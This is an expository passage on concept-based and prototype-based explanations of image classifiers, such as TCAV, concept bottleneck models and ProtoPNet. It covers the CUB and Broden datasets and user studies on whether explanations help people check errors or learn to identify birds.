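# Concept-based explanations of AI predictions, and whether they help people learn and check errors

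## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for an AI model's output in terms of properties that have human names, which researchers call concepts. If a program labels a photograph "bedroom", the explanation might list a bed, a lamp and a tapestry, with a number for how much each counts towards the label. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human has fixed. "Striped chest" or "curved beak" would qualify, but the brightness of a single pixel would not.

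The models discussed here are mostly image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a label from a fixed list, such as one of 200 bird species. Developers collect photographs that are already correctly labeled, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers inside the classifier until its labels match the given ones. They do not write rules for telling the species apart. The resulting classifier can be very accurate, but training does not produce reasons that a person could read, so explanation methods try to supply them.

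### One photo, four explanations

Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, once labelled a photo of a Marsh Wren as a House Wren. The two are easy to confuse, though only the Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used this photo in interviews with Merlin's users and drew up four explanations of the app's answer. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to the app's model, but each takes the same form as explanations produced by existing methods.

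The first is a heatmap, which lays colour over the photo, with red marking the regions that count as evidence for "House Wren". A user can see where the evidence is and notice, for example, that the red misses the eyebrow. The heatmap doesn't show why a region matters. Red over the head could mean that the model picked up the head's colour, its shape or the missing stripe. Many of the users also complained that the red just covered the bird.

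An example-based explanation shows the photo next to the House Wren photos from the training data that the model treats as most similar. Anyone can understand this at a glance and compare the photos themselves. But the explanation does not identify which features the similarity is based on. Two small brown birds look alike in many ways, and here the difference that matters is one pale line above the eye.

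The concept-based version lists named properties, each with a positive or negative weight, and gives a total score for the species. In an invented example, the list for this photo includes "white eyebrow: absent". A user who sees a white eyebrow on the bird knows that this entry is wrong. Such a specific mistake is harder to find with either of the other two forms. But the list does not show where in the photo a concept should appear, and its weights have no familiar scale. One birder asked whether 1.7 was a good number. The list also leaves out anything the model responds to that is not one of the named concepts.

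A prototype-based explanation draws boxes on the photo and pairs each box with a similar-looking patch from a training photo of a House Wren, such as a wing with a wing. Unlike the list of concepts, it shows where to look, and it needs no vocabulary. But it doesn't show in what respect the patches match, so a beginner may not know whether to compare the wings' colour, their barring or the way the feathers fold.

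Concept-based and prototype-based explanations both break an output into pieces that a person can look at one by one, and both are called part-based explanations.

### One output or the whole model, built in or added later

All four mock-ups are local explanations, meaning that each explains one output for one photo. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general or for a whole class. The weights that link beds and lamps to "bedroom" across thousands of pictures form a global explanation, and marking which of those objects appear in one picture turns it into a local one. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues regard the ability to explain more than one picture as a particular strength of concepts, because a heatmap covers only one.

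Methods also differ in whether the explanation is part of the model or comes from a separate procedure applied after training. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) separates transparent models, which are explainable by design because a user can read their reasons directly, from post-hoc methods, which explain models that are not transparent. A concept bottleneck model is explainable by design. It first predicts concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts.

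Post-hoc explanations can look the same as explanations from models that are interpretable by design. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that produces heatmaps for an existing classifier. BagNet, a classifier that is interpretable by design, also produces heatmaps, but these show the evidence it used to choose a class. It collects evidence for each class from small regions of the image, adds it up and returns the class with the highest sum. A list of concepts can likewise be part of the calculation that produced the label or a reconstruction made afterwards, and a reconstruction can be wrong about the model even when every concept on the list is visible in the photo. Explanations from models that are interpretable by design can also mislead, because a component named "striped chest" may respond to something other than the chest.

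### Where the concepts come from: CUB and Broden

Somebody has to supply the names of the concepts. A post-hoc concept method needs a probe dataset, which is a set of images with concept labels. It runs the trained model on these images to find out which concepts go with which outputs. A concept bottleneck model usually needs similar labels for training. Few large datasets have concept labels, and much of the research has relied on the same two.

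The first is CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photos of 200 species from the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to filter and annotate them. The workers marked the positions of 15 body parts and answered 28 groups of questions about colour, pattern and shape. Belly colour, for instance, has 15 possible answers. The answers make 312 attributes, each present or absent. Their vocabulary comes from an online tool for identifying birds, so it is at least close to what birders use. Bird species suit experiments on explanation because most people cannot tell them apart unaided. Some pairs, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert bird watchers.

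CUB's concept labels are less reliable than its popularity suggests. A single worker with no special knowledge of birds judged the attributes of each photo, and workers differed over, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), therefore took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crow photos had black wings, all crows got black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Much later work uses this version. The vote removes noise, but it can also label a bird as having a striped breast when the photo shows it only from behind. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels agree with the judgements on individual photos for only about 82% of pairs of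 image and concept. A study using CUB may thus count a concept as "correct" when it isn't visible in the photo. Caltech also warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, a large collection on which developers often train a network first, so a classifier may already have been trained on some of the test photos, which could distort its accuracy figures.

Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset, covers everyday scenes instead. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built it by merging five existing datasets and reducing their labels to 1,197 plain English words for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can carry several, so a black spot on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Researchers often use Broden to explain scene classifiers, which assign labels such as "kitchen" or "corn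 field". Bau and colleagues note a limit that every probe dataset shares. If part of a model responds to something that people would recognise but Broden has no label for, the method will not find it.

The two datasets have different weaknesses as tests of whether explanations help people. In the scene dataset, concepts such as "bed" are easy to recognise, but hardly anyone needs help to recognise a bedroom. In CUB, the task is hard enough for help to matter, but some of the concepts are also hard to recognise.

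### Five things that studies measure

Whether an explanation "works" depends on what the participants in a study had to do. Studies often use one of five measures, and a good result on one leaves much unknown about whether the explanation works by the others.

| Measure | What the participant does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Names the explanation or model they would rather use | Whether their decisions improve |
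| Predicting the output | Works out what the model will answer | Whether that answer is right |
| Accuracy with support | Does the task with the model's help | Whether the explanation helped, or only the label |
| Resistance to the model's errors | Does the task where the model is wrong | Whether they also reject right answers |
| Accuracy after support is removed | Does the task alone, after a period with the model | Whether practice alone would have done as much |

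Accuracy with support is the easiest of these measures to misread. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues asked people to sort photos of two sparrow species. Each participant saw ten photos, and the model labelled eight correctly. People without support got 73% right. Copying the model's label every time would have scored 80% while catching none of its errors, so the researchers included a group that saw the label without an explanation. That group got 79% right. The group that also saw the concepts got 82%, which was nine points above the unsupported group but not reliably different from the label-only group.

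Measuring learning requires yet another study design. Bogani and colleagues gave participants no feedback on their answers, partly to limit learning from one photo to the next, and never tested them afterward without the model. They contrast their work with an earlier study of games, in which people played unaided, then with explanations, then unaided again. Only the change between the two unaided rounds is evidence about learning.

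*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) shows that explanations can do well on one measure and poorly on another. It tested Grad-CAM, BagNet and two prototype-based models with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants preferred to have explanations, and on average would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. In one task, they saw a bird photo with four candidate answers, each with its own Grad-CAM heatmap and no species name. When the model was wrong, the heatmaps helped participants identify the answer it had given, which they did 53.6% of the time, but did little to help them find the correct answer, which they picked 26.4% of the time. Guessing would achieve 25% in either case.

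When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 53.6% with ProtoPNet, a prototype-based model. They relied too much on the model even when the explanation was part-based. The ProtoPNet figure needs some caution, because *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the model's similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so people did not see the process the model follows. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to the choice among four heatmaps.

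Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well people could predict a scene classifier's output using concept-based explanations. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a picture, and the explanation's weights turned the ticks into a score for each of four classes. With eight concepts, the top score matched the model's output 64.8% of the time. Another group, which saw example pictures instead of ticking concepts, guessed the output correctly 60.0% of the time. The difference is small given how widely individuals varied.

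### The argument for concept-based explanations

The hope is that people who see a model's reasons in familiar terms will catch its mistakes and pick up some of its skill. For that to follow, four premises have to hold:

1. People can recognise the parts.
2. The parts shown drive the output.
3. Checking the parts, or studying them, improves a person's judgement.
4. The parts are few enough to use.

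Preference is not among them. People could like these explanations very much while all four premises were false.

The dispute over red and reddish-brown bellies indicates that the first premise is less trivial than it sounds. When a user disagrees with an explanation about a concept, the user may be wrong.

The second premise, faithfulness, matters more for some uses than for others. A classifier might recognise House Wrens by the garden fences they tend to sit on, while its explanation lists a brown back and a short tail. A user who wants to verify the label could carefully check the back and tail, find that both match, and accept the label without having tested how the model got its answer. The explanation is more useful to a beginner who wants to learn the species, because these marks are worth knowing however the classifier works. Wrong marks would harm the learner, as would a persuasive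 list attached to the wrong bird.

The third premise joins two claims with an "or", one about verification and one about learning. People verify a prediction while they can see the explanation, but what they learn has to last after the explanation is taken away. A person might do well at either without the other.

The fourth conflicts with the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues show a single "bedroom" prediction that takes 37 weighted concepts to explain, and ProtoPNet compares a photo with ten prototypes for every species it considers. A shorter list is easier to read, but the classifier still uses the cues left out, and those cues may have decided the label.

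## How named concepts and visual prototypes produce an explanation

Researchers can get a concept such as "striped chest" into an explanation by searching for it inside an existing classifier or by making it a step in the classifier's calculation. They can also drop the name and compare the photo with stored pictures of bird parts. In each case the classifier is a neural network, which computes in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives each class a score. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The earlier layers' activations hold much of what the network has extracted from the photo, but none of them is named.

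### Finding a concept inside a trained network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a post-hoc test of whether a concept matters to a network. One of the paper's examples is whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras.

The analyst gathers pictures of any striped things and a second set of random pictures. The pictures need not come from the training data, and some of the experiments used only 30 from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. If that layer has 500 activations, each picture becomes a point in a space with 500 dimensions. A linear classifier then places a flat boundary between the striped pictures and the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the arrow at right angles to this boundary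 that points to the striped side.

To see whether the direction matters for zebras, the analyst takes a zebra photo, moves its activations a tiny step along the CAV and checks whether the zebra score goes up or down. The rate of change is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In this formula, f(x) is the photo's activations, h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score, and v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h is the list of slopes, one per activation. Suppose the layer has only two activations, with slopes 3 and −1, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. Because S is positive, making this photo's activations slightly more "striped" raises the zebra score.

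The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 photos out of 100, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of S counts, so the TCAV score shows how consistently stripes push the model towards "zebra", but not how strongly. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of S instead.

The procedure always produces a CAV, even from two sets of random pictures. To guard against meaningless CAVs, the analyst repeats the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and tests whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. A meaningless direction is as likely to lower the model's output for "zebra" as to raise it, so its scores should average about 0.5.

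This test does not check whether the concept's name fits the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their closeness to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs wear suits and ties. The vector represents whatever the example pictures have in common, whether or not the analyst intended it. It also depends on the contrasting pictures. The analyst can distinguish closely related concepts, such as stripes and dots, more finely by using pictures of one as counterexamples for the other instead of random pictures.

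TCAV describes a whole class and needs someone to think of the concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of concepts and added explanations for single photos. A language model supplies candidate attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a breed of dog. A segmentation model then outlines the regions of the photos that match each attribute. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear often enough and together cover enough of the animal. It builds each CAV from the outlined regions alone, so that the sofa behind the dog does not become part of "floppy ears". To calculate the CAV, it takes the average activations for regions that show the concept and subtracts the average for regions that show other concepts. Elisha and colleagues chose this calculation over training a linear classifier because it is simpler and earlier work had found it more robust.

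To weigh a concept in one photo, ConEx blanks out the regions where the concept appears and measures the fall in the class's probability as a fraction of its original value. If blanking out the ears took "beagle" from 0.80 to 0.60, the ears would get a weight of 0.25. This measures the effect of removing the concept completely, whereas TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step. But a photo with a hole in it is unlike the photos the network trained on, so the hole itself may cause some of the fall.

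### Fitting a weighted sum to a model's outputs

Another post-hoc approach is ordinary regression, using only the network's outputs. It produces lists like the one Ramaswamy and colleagues showed for "bedroom". The researcher runs the trained network on a probe dataset and gives each concept a weight, chosen so that the sum of the weights of the concepts in a picture best predicts the network's output. If "bed" gets 3, "lamp" gets 1 and "stove" gets −2, a picture with a bed and a lamp scores 4 for "bedroom". A penalty on large weights can push most of them to zero, which keeps the list short.

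The regression is fitted to predict the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the network labels a hospital ward a bedroom, the fitted sum should too. Researchers can test this by counting how often the sum and the network agree on new pictures. But agreement doesn't show that the network uses the concepts in the sum, because the regression only finds associations. If pillows nearly always lie on beds in the probe dataset, the regression may put the weight on "bed" even though the network responds to pillows.

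The sum becomes exact when the concepts take part in the calculation. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier with this property. At some layer, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Only the rewritten version goes on to the later layers, so the label cannot depend on anything else. The later layers are designed so that, for any given photo, their calculation amounts to multiplying by a fixed set of weights and adding up. The score for "school bus" therefore splits exactly into one contribution per dictionary entry. In one photo, an entry that responds to yellow contributes 4.3% of the score. The entries have no names, so a person has to look at what activates an entry and decide whether "yellow" is a fair description. That description may be inaccurate even though the contributions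 are exact.

Searching an existing network for concepts also works only if the network has learned them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on CUB by training linear classifiers to read the 112 bird concepts from a standard network's activations. The classifiers got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for a network trained to predict the concepts. Both error rates look better than they should because most concepts are absent from most birds. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reported absences, the standard network reached 0.77 and the concept-trained network 0.92. If developers already know which concepts practitioners use, these results are a reason to train the network on them from the start.

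### Putting the concepts inside the calculation

In a concept bottleneck model, or CBM, the concept encoder g turns the photo x into one number per concept, and the label predictor f turns those numbers into the label. The whole model is

y = f(g(x))

so f never receives the photo itself. The idea is older than current networks. Researchers built face and animal recognisers along these lines in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple recipe: take a standard network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and reward each unit during training for matching its concept label. The encoder g remains a large network that nobody can read. The predictor f is usually small, and for the birds it was a single weighted sum per species.

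In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on CBMs and found that the weighted sum is by far the most popular choice for f. They also note that the design assumes the concepts capture everything in the photo that bears on the label. If two species differ only in leg colour and the list has no concept for legs, the model must either confuse them or encode the difference in another concept's value, which is called leakage.

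### A worked example with invented numbers

Bogani and colleagues illustrate their six-concept CBM for two sparrow species with a bird whose striped chest the model fails to detect. The example here keeps three of the six concepts, but all its numbers are invented.

Species A gets 2 points for a striped chest, 1 point for a white throat and −2 points for a warm-coloured eyebrow, plus a constant of −0.5. The bird in the photo has all three marks. The encoder detects the throat and the eyebrow but misses the stripes.

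| | Weight for A | Model's value | Points | Corrected value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| White throat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Constant | | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| Score | | | −1.5 | | 0.5 |
| Probability of A | | | 0.18 | | 0.62 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns a score into a probability. A score of −1.5 gives a probability of 0.18 for species A, so the model predicts "species B". The user sees stripes in the photo and switches "striped chest" on, which is called an intervention. The model then recalculates only f, without processing the photo again. The new score is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, and the label changes to "species A".

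Users can also test "what if" questions with the same controls, for example by switching off the eyebrow to see how much the probability changes. In this example, switching off the eyebrow and leaving the stripes undetected also gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and again a probability of 0.62. This change is wrong because the bird does have the eyebrow, but it affects the label exactly as the correct change does. The reliability of the new label therefore depends on how well the user judges the marks.

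The table treats each concept as present or absent, but most CBMs pass on intermediate values. If the encoder had given the stripes 0.3, the score would have been −0.9 and the probability 0.29. Such values can represent doubt about a mark half in shadow. They also leave more room for leakage, because the difference between 0.3 and 0.4 can carry information that f uses, while a user reads both as "probably not striped".

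### Training, and what happens to corrections

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from photos, and f learns separately to predict the label from the true concept labels. The two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn together by minimising one total,

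label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer means nothing in particular, and with a very large λ it behaves like the sequential version.

They tried all three on CUB and on knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports these errors:

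| Training | Wrong species on CUB | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, no concept training | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, which makes sense because radiologists assign the grade from the same concepts. On the bird task, it reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Joint training lost the least accuracy because it can adjust the concepts to help predict the label.

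That freedom becomes a drawback when somebody corrects a concept. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by copying in the true values from the dataset, so the results apply to a user who never makes a mistake. In the knee task, correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections but did best with all ten concepts corrected, because its predictor had learned from true concept values. One joint model with a very small λ did slightly worse after the corrections than before, because its "bone spur" unit had drifted so far from representing bone spurs that replacing its output with the true value made the prediction less accurate.

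When a user confirms that a concept is present, that "yes" must be converted into a number for f. In the bird models with sequential or joint training, f receives unbounded raw scores, so there is no obvious value for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also changed related concepts together, because a user who says that the wing is red implies that it isn't black. When they trained a joint model whose f receives probabilities between 0 and 1, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

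In the knee X-ray model, f, the part that makes a prediction from the concepts, was a small network with three layers. Replacing it with a weighted sum made corrections less effective, although accuracy before any correction was about the same. The reason remains unexplained. The result matters because most CBMs now use a weighted sum, and it suggests that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will respond to a user's corrections.

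Switching a concept off is more ambiguous than switching it on. Knab and colleagues point out that a zero can mean that the model found little evidence for the concept, found evidence against it, or could not tell. If a sparrow faces away from the camera, the photo doesn't show whether its chest is striped. In the worked example, a user who doesn't know has no button for "unknown", and choosing "absent" lowers species A's score by two points.

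### Concept lists from language models

Many later CBMs use other models instead of human concept labels. Knab and colleagues distinguish between using these models to choose and define the concepts and using them to detect the concepts in a photo.

To choose the concepts, developers ask a language model for visible features that distinguish the classes, and it returns phrases such as "striped chest". To measure how well each phrase fits a photo, they often use CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns the photo and the phrase into lists of numbers of the same length, called vectors. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the phrase probably fits the photo. The concept value is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Developers then train only f, which predicts the species from the concept values. They use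 the species labels they already have, so nobody has to label the features in each photo.

Using a vision-language model to detect concepts makes CBMs possible for tasks without concept labels, and Knab and colleagues describe a clear shift towards this approach. They note that it may replace one demanding assumption with another, since developers no longer need labels but do need a model that detects the concepts reliably. A model that is good at matching images to "a photo of a sparrow" may be poor at telling a warm-coloured eyebrow from a pale one, and developers without labels have nothing to check its answers against.

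*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficulty, a "linearity problem" through which recent CBMs bypass the bottleneck altogether. This could happen because the label predictor is a weighted sum of cosines. If all vectors have the same length, each cosine is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the photo's vector, so the label predictor is also just a weighted sum of those numbers. With enough varied phrases on the list, training can arrive at the same classifier it would have found without any concepts, whatever the phrases say, so high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts were well chosen. Tapli and colleagues propose a measure for judging a set of concepts beforehand.

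Some developers first use a procedure to find recurring patterns in the data, then look for names for them, as with the dictionary entries in FaCT. This can reveal cues that no expert would have listed, but it can also produce hundreds or thousands of patterns, many more than anyone could inspect.

### Matching parts to stored pictures

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that uses prototypes instead of named concepts. The prototypes are pieces of training photos stored for each species, and ProtoPNet compares them with pieces of the photo it is classifying.

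A standard network first turns the 224-by-224-pixel photo into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128 to 512 numbers that describes the features the network extracted at that position. A prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for CUB, ten per species.

The model then measures the distance d between a prototype's vector and each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity:

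similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. When the cell and the prototype are far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and the similarity is close to 0. As the distance shrinks, the denominator approaches ε and the similarity rises steeply. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photo of a Clay-colored Sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's Sparrow's head. Ignoring ε, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

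The model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. This maximum indicates whether the part appears anywhere in the photo, and the cell where it occurs determines the box that users see in the explanation. The calculation does not otherwise use position, so a head prototype's best match can be on a wing.

Finally, the model scores each species with a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities. At the start of training, a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all others a weight of −0.5. If the two heads were the only prototypes, the Clay-colored Sparrow would score 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the Brewer's Sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

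Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, one term pulls at least one cell of each photo towards a prototype of the photo's own species, and another pushes its cells away from the prototypes of other species. After this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture to show a user. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype's vector with that of the nearest cell from any training photo of the same species. Each prototype then matches a patch of a real photo exactly, and the user sees that patch. Replacing the vectors could damage the classifier, but Chen and colleagues show that the damage is limited under certain conditions, chiefly that each prototype moves only a short way. The third stage readjusts the weights of the final sum.

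An earlier prototype network used a decoder, a component that generates a picture from a vector, but on natural photos its pictures did not look realistic. Projection avoids this problem by using a real image patch instead. A person still might not find the matched patches similar, because the model compares their vectors rather than what a person sees.

Later designs still compare images with prototypes but change how the prototypes are organised or used. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers in this line of work. ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, because several species can have a striped chest. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, where each step tests whether one part is present. PIP-Net can withhold a prediction when no prototype matches with confidence. LucidPPN, a recent design, separates out colour so the explanation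 can show whether colour accounts for a match, though shape and texture remain mixed together.

### Giving each concept its own pictures

A CBM names its concepts but has no pictures of them, so a user of the sparrow CBM can see that the model has marked "striped chest" as absent but cannot see what it counts as a striped chest. ProtoPNet shows pictures but doesn't name the concepts in them. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) combine the two designs in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*.

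The model first cuts the photo into parts with a segmentation model. It then compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, each of which has its own list of concepts. Each part gets the concepts of the prototype it most resembles, as yes-or-no values, and a label predictor uses these values to predict the label, as in any other concept bottleneck model (CBM). A user can print the prototypes as a table of pictures and their concepts, and look for rows where the two don't match. The table also defines each concept. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", the model labels a part "red" only if the part's closest match is one of those two.

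A prototype's picture would explain little if the prototype's vector held information that the picture doesn't show. To prevent this, the model draws each prototype as a picture, converts the picture back into a vector and uses only that new vector. Halfway through training, it also replaces every drawn prototype with the closest real image part, which avoids the unrealistic pictures that the earlier decoder network produced.

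The extra structure reduces accuracy only slightly. On CUB, the model named the species correctly in 63.4% of cases, against 63.6% for a standard CBM. On photos of celebrities' faces, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5%. For CUB, however, Colamonaco and colleagues did not cut the bird photos into parts, so each prototype is a whole photo with a long list of concepts beside it. A user who finds "striped chest" in the list learns which birds the model treats as striped, but not whether it was responding to the chest. Their evidence for the claim that people can check the table by eye is a selection of rows in which picture and concepts plainly agree.

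Corrections also work differently because the concepts are linked. When a user switches "striped chest" on, the model can rule out every prototype without one and select again from the rest, which may change other concepts too. This made corrections more effective on CUB, where marks tend to occur together, but changing one concept at a time worked better on the faces. In the worked example, the closest remaining prototype might have stripes and a white throat but no warm-coloured eyebrow. The score would then be 2.5 and the probability of species A 0.92. A new mistake about the eyebrow would make the model far more confident in the correct label.

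### Labels needed and changes allowed

The methods differ widely in how much labelling they need beyond each picture's class, and in what users can do when they disagree with an explanation.

| Method | Extra labels | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | A small set of example pictures for each concept | The concept under test |
| Fitted weighted sum | Every concept on every probe picture | The list of concepts offered to the fit |
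| CBM | Every concept on the training pictures, or a vision-language model instead | Concept values for one picture |
| ProtoPNet | None for parts or concepts | The set of prototypes, by deletion |
| Prototype-grounded CBM | Concept labels and a way to cut out parts | Concept values, the matched prototype, and the prototypes and their concepts |

Almost all the labeling a CBM needs is for training its encoder. Bogani and colleagues trained theirs on 28,470 concept values for birds, while 51 photos of the two sparrow species were enough for the label predictor. However, concept labels can reduce the number of training examples needed. On the knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as a standard network trained on all of it. If a doctor is already examining an X-ray, noting the bone spurs may take less effort than finding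 another patient. ProtoPNet needs the least labeling, although its developers did crop the photos using the rectangular box that CUB provides around each bird.

With the two post-hoc methods, a user can ask a different question but has no way to change the network's prediction. Someone who disagrees with a weight for "bed" can only report it to whoever maintains the network. A CBM lets the user change the prediction, but only for the photo at hand. If the encoder misses striped chests whenever the light is poor, the user has to switch that concept on in each photo.

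A correction to a prototype applies to every later picture the model classifies. Elhadri and colleagues describe work in which people inspected a model's prototypes and removed those that responded to the background. This is difficult when one patch shows several things, such as a wing against a branch, because the person must guess which one the model uses. Naming the concepts makes this easier. Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately trained a model on faulty concept labels for coloured handwritten digits, then relabelled the prototypes whose pictures and concepts disagreed. Accuracy on the concepts rose from 92.8% to 97.8%. A handwritten 4 labelled "5" is easy to spot, but repairing a bird model in the same way would take someone who can tell from a small picture whether the chest is striped.

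## Resemblance to the way experts reason

People who build concept bottleneck models or sets of prototypes usually choose to show the features that experts use. Birders talk about eyebrows and wingbars, and dermatologists about dots and pigmented lines, so an explanation in those terms should be easy for experts to follow and useful for beginners to study. This argument combines a claim about what people want with a claim about how well they perform.

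### What Merlin's users wanted

The interviews with users of the bird app Merlin are evidence about what people want. Kim and colleagues advertised on Twitter and in online birding and AI groups, then chose 20 volunteers whose knowledge of birds and AI varied as widely as possible. Seven knew little about birds, six had been birding for a few years or could identify most local species, and seven had more experience or worked with birds. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, eight knew the basics or had taken a course, and five worked with or studied it. All but one used Merlin at least once a week.

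Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers showed participants three photos with Merlin's real answers. The app correctly identified an Evening Grosbeak in one, mistook the Marsh Wren for a House Wren in another, and mistook the bird in the third for a Ruby-throated Hummingbird, an error that people wouldn't make. The researchers then introduced the four mock-ups (heatmap, examples, concepts and prototypes) in random order. They asked what participants liked and disliked about each one, whether they wanted it in the app, and how much it helped them understand the answer.

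Fourteen of the 20 participants liked prototypes best. Some said that comparing parts was how they thought about birds themselves, or how birders teach each other. Others liked the boxes that located each part in their own photo, and one was glad that the pictures avoided "the whole language issue". Only the first of these reasons concerns resemblance to expert reasoning. Participants also found concept lists close to the way birders reason, yet they tended to prefer prototypes, so the pictures probably explain much of the preference.

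Participants still had plenty of praise for the concept lists. One experienced birder said, "This is what a person looks for basically when they're identifying a bird." Another said people learned to identify birds this way before the technology existed. A third participant liked being able to disagree with a single concept, and would reject an answer that relied on red feathers if the bird had none. Three people liked the total score because they took it as a sign of the app's confidence.

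The complaints suggest that the lists resembled expert reasoning more in form than in content. Four participants found the concepts in the mock-ups, such as "long beak", "black feathers" and "white body", too generic. One of them suggested "underbelly, chest, rump, wing, wingbars, neck, head, cap" instead. Seven asked for numbers that were easier to understand. Four found the format overwhelming or unattractive, including one who said, "I sort of tune out with numbers after a while." The calculations tended to overwhelm people who knew little about AI, while some who worked with AI wanted more technical detail.

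Participants criticized prototypes less harshly. They found the display cluttered, could not always tell what a patch was meant to show, and thought some of the parts were of little use. One said, "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." Kim and colleagues responded with a design that combines the two formats. Boxes mark a few parts of the user's photo, and tapping a box opens the matching prototype with a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Birders would help choose the parts, which would exclude the feet of most species. The app would show scores only to users who wanted them.

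Fourteen participants, though not exactly the same fourteen, said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. Only seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. They knew the app might rely on different features from those birders use, but this did not worry them much. One hoped it would draw attention to marks that people had overlooked, and also pointed out that birders usually learn from mentors, whom many people have no way of meeting.

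The study recorded perceptions and intentions but did not compare how well participants identified birds with and without the explanations, so it does not show that anyone would learn from them. The explanations were mock-ups, so the reactions apply to a well-prepared example of each format. Explanations computed from Merlin's own model might have contained stranger parts. The participants were regular users of one app, and some combinations of birding and AI knowledge included only one or two people.

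A few participants raised similar doubts. Two who knew about explanation methods asked whether the app really recognised the concepts before identifying the bird, or whether a separate program had produced the concept list afterwards. Another thought that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would be "detrimental" to people trying to learn, because they would believe and remember it.

### Field marks and melanoma criteria

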